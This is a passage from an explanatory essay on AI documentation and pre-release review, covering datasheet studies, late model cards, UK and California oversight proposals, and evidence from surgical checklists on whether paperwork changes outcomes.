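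Lifting the restriction may require another judgement. In the earlier example of a model retrained to count part-time experience, the ratio rose to 0.78, just under the 0.80 mark. The approver would then have to refuse to lift the restriction, or reopen the decision and ask whether the remaining difference reflects what the job requires. Rounding up would defeat the purpose of setting the mark in advance.

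The vendor's manager must separately decide whether to release version 2.1 to other customers. If the vendor releases it, the instructions for use should describe the restriction and the reason for it. Otherwise the next employer would have to discover the same problem through its own applicants.

### Field studies of documentation

There is reasonable evidence that documents help people notice problems, but much less that they change what organisations release. In a study published in 2021, Karen Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while they worked. The 11 who also received a datasheet raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. The study was small, and none of the engineers was under pressure from a manager to deliver a product.

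In 2022, Amy Heger and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners at a large technology company and had them answer questions from a datasheet. The practitioners did not connect the questions with the ethical risks those questions were meant to reveal. They usually improvised their data documentation, and they wanted a process that fitted their existing tools.

In *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation* (2024), Amy Winecoff and Miranda Bogen reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and about 20 studies of how people used them. They identified several ways documentation could improve governance, such as informing others about risks and making developers think about ethics. The studies showed that this often fails because staff have too little time and few incentives to write good documents, teams communicate poorly, and people with concerns lack the power to act on them.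 These are mostly organisational problems that a better template would not fix.

Test results can stop a project when managers are willing to act on them. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring tool after its engineers found that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The engineers corrected that fault but could not be sure that the tool would not discriminate in other ways. Amazon said that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. One case does not show how often this happens, and companies rarely publicise the products they cancel.

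### Documents published after the release

Outsiders cannot use a document before deployment if the developer publishes it after release. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025, describing it as experimental, and published a short model card on 16 April. OpenAI launched its deep research tool on 2 February 2025 and published the system card on 25 February. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August.

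A company may finish its tests weeks before it finishes the document, so late publication does not prove that the internal review was late. But a customer cannot tell whether it was. Frontier developers in California now have to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. This requirement addresses the delay but not the quality of the decision to release the model.

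In the UK, the government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but only with the developers' cooperation. Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee criticised this arrangement in November 2026. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, or any action when the Institute and the company disagree about the model's safety. The committee found ten gaps in the UK's arrangements and made recommendations on each. Several concern review before release: the UK has no defined levels of acceptable risk, no legal power to obtain access to models, no independent verification of safety claims, no requirement for safety evidence before release and no power to halt a deployment.

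The most fundamental gap concerns acceptable risk. In the hiring example, the employer both made the estimate of 36 and chose the limit of 40. The committee argues that a government accountable to Parliament must ultimately decide which risks from frontier AI society should accept. Both a government and a developer would find it difficult to set such a limit for risks that nobody can measure well, but the developer also has a product to sell.

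*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US think tank Carnegie Endowment, starts from California's law and would give companies more freedom to choose their methods. It describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may lock in bad rules if they act early and leave the public exposed if they wait. Under California's approach, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies have powers to verify their claims. The evidence then helps lawmakers write better rules later. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect that California will have to strengthen its capacity for outside evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

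Verification can expose a false claim, but it cannot stop a release that a company has described honestly and others consider too dangerous, so the committee also wants a power to halt deployment. Verification is also expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into a hack of the AI company Hugging Face used $400,000 worth of model usage, with credits provided by OpenAI. It also reports that California passed a bill to certify independent verifiers by 2028. Few people who can do this work are independent of the industry. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

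### The box-ticking objection

Critics of documentation requirements argue that staff will fill in the forms, reviewers will check that the forms are complete, and the organisation will release what it was going to release anyway. The paperwork would then do harm by taking time away from testing and making a bad decision look careful.

Surgery offers better evidence than AI does on whether using a safety document improves outcomes. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% at eight hospitals that introduced a one-page safety checklist. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues reported that deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% at 101 hospitals in Ontario after the Canadian province had its hospitals adopt surgical checklists. That difference could easily be chance, although the hospitals said they almost always used the checklist. The Ontario hospitals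 started with a lower death rate, so they had less room to improve. A common explanation is that the first hospitals trained their teams and changed how they worked, while many in Ontario mainly added a form.

Completed forms alone don't show that a review is effective, but an organisation can test its reviews by counting what they change. Suppose a company's reviewers have approved all of the last 50 systems without conditions. If each system had a one in ten chance of deserving something stricter, competent reviewers would approve all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. However, builders who expect a hard review may fix or drop weak systems before submitting them, which the company can check by looking for withdrawn proposals and late corrections. It can also submit a file with a known fault, such as a bias report on the wrong version, without telling the reviewers, and see whether anyone sends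 it back.
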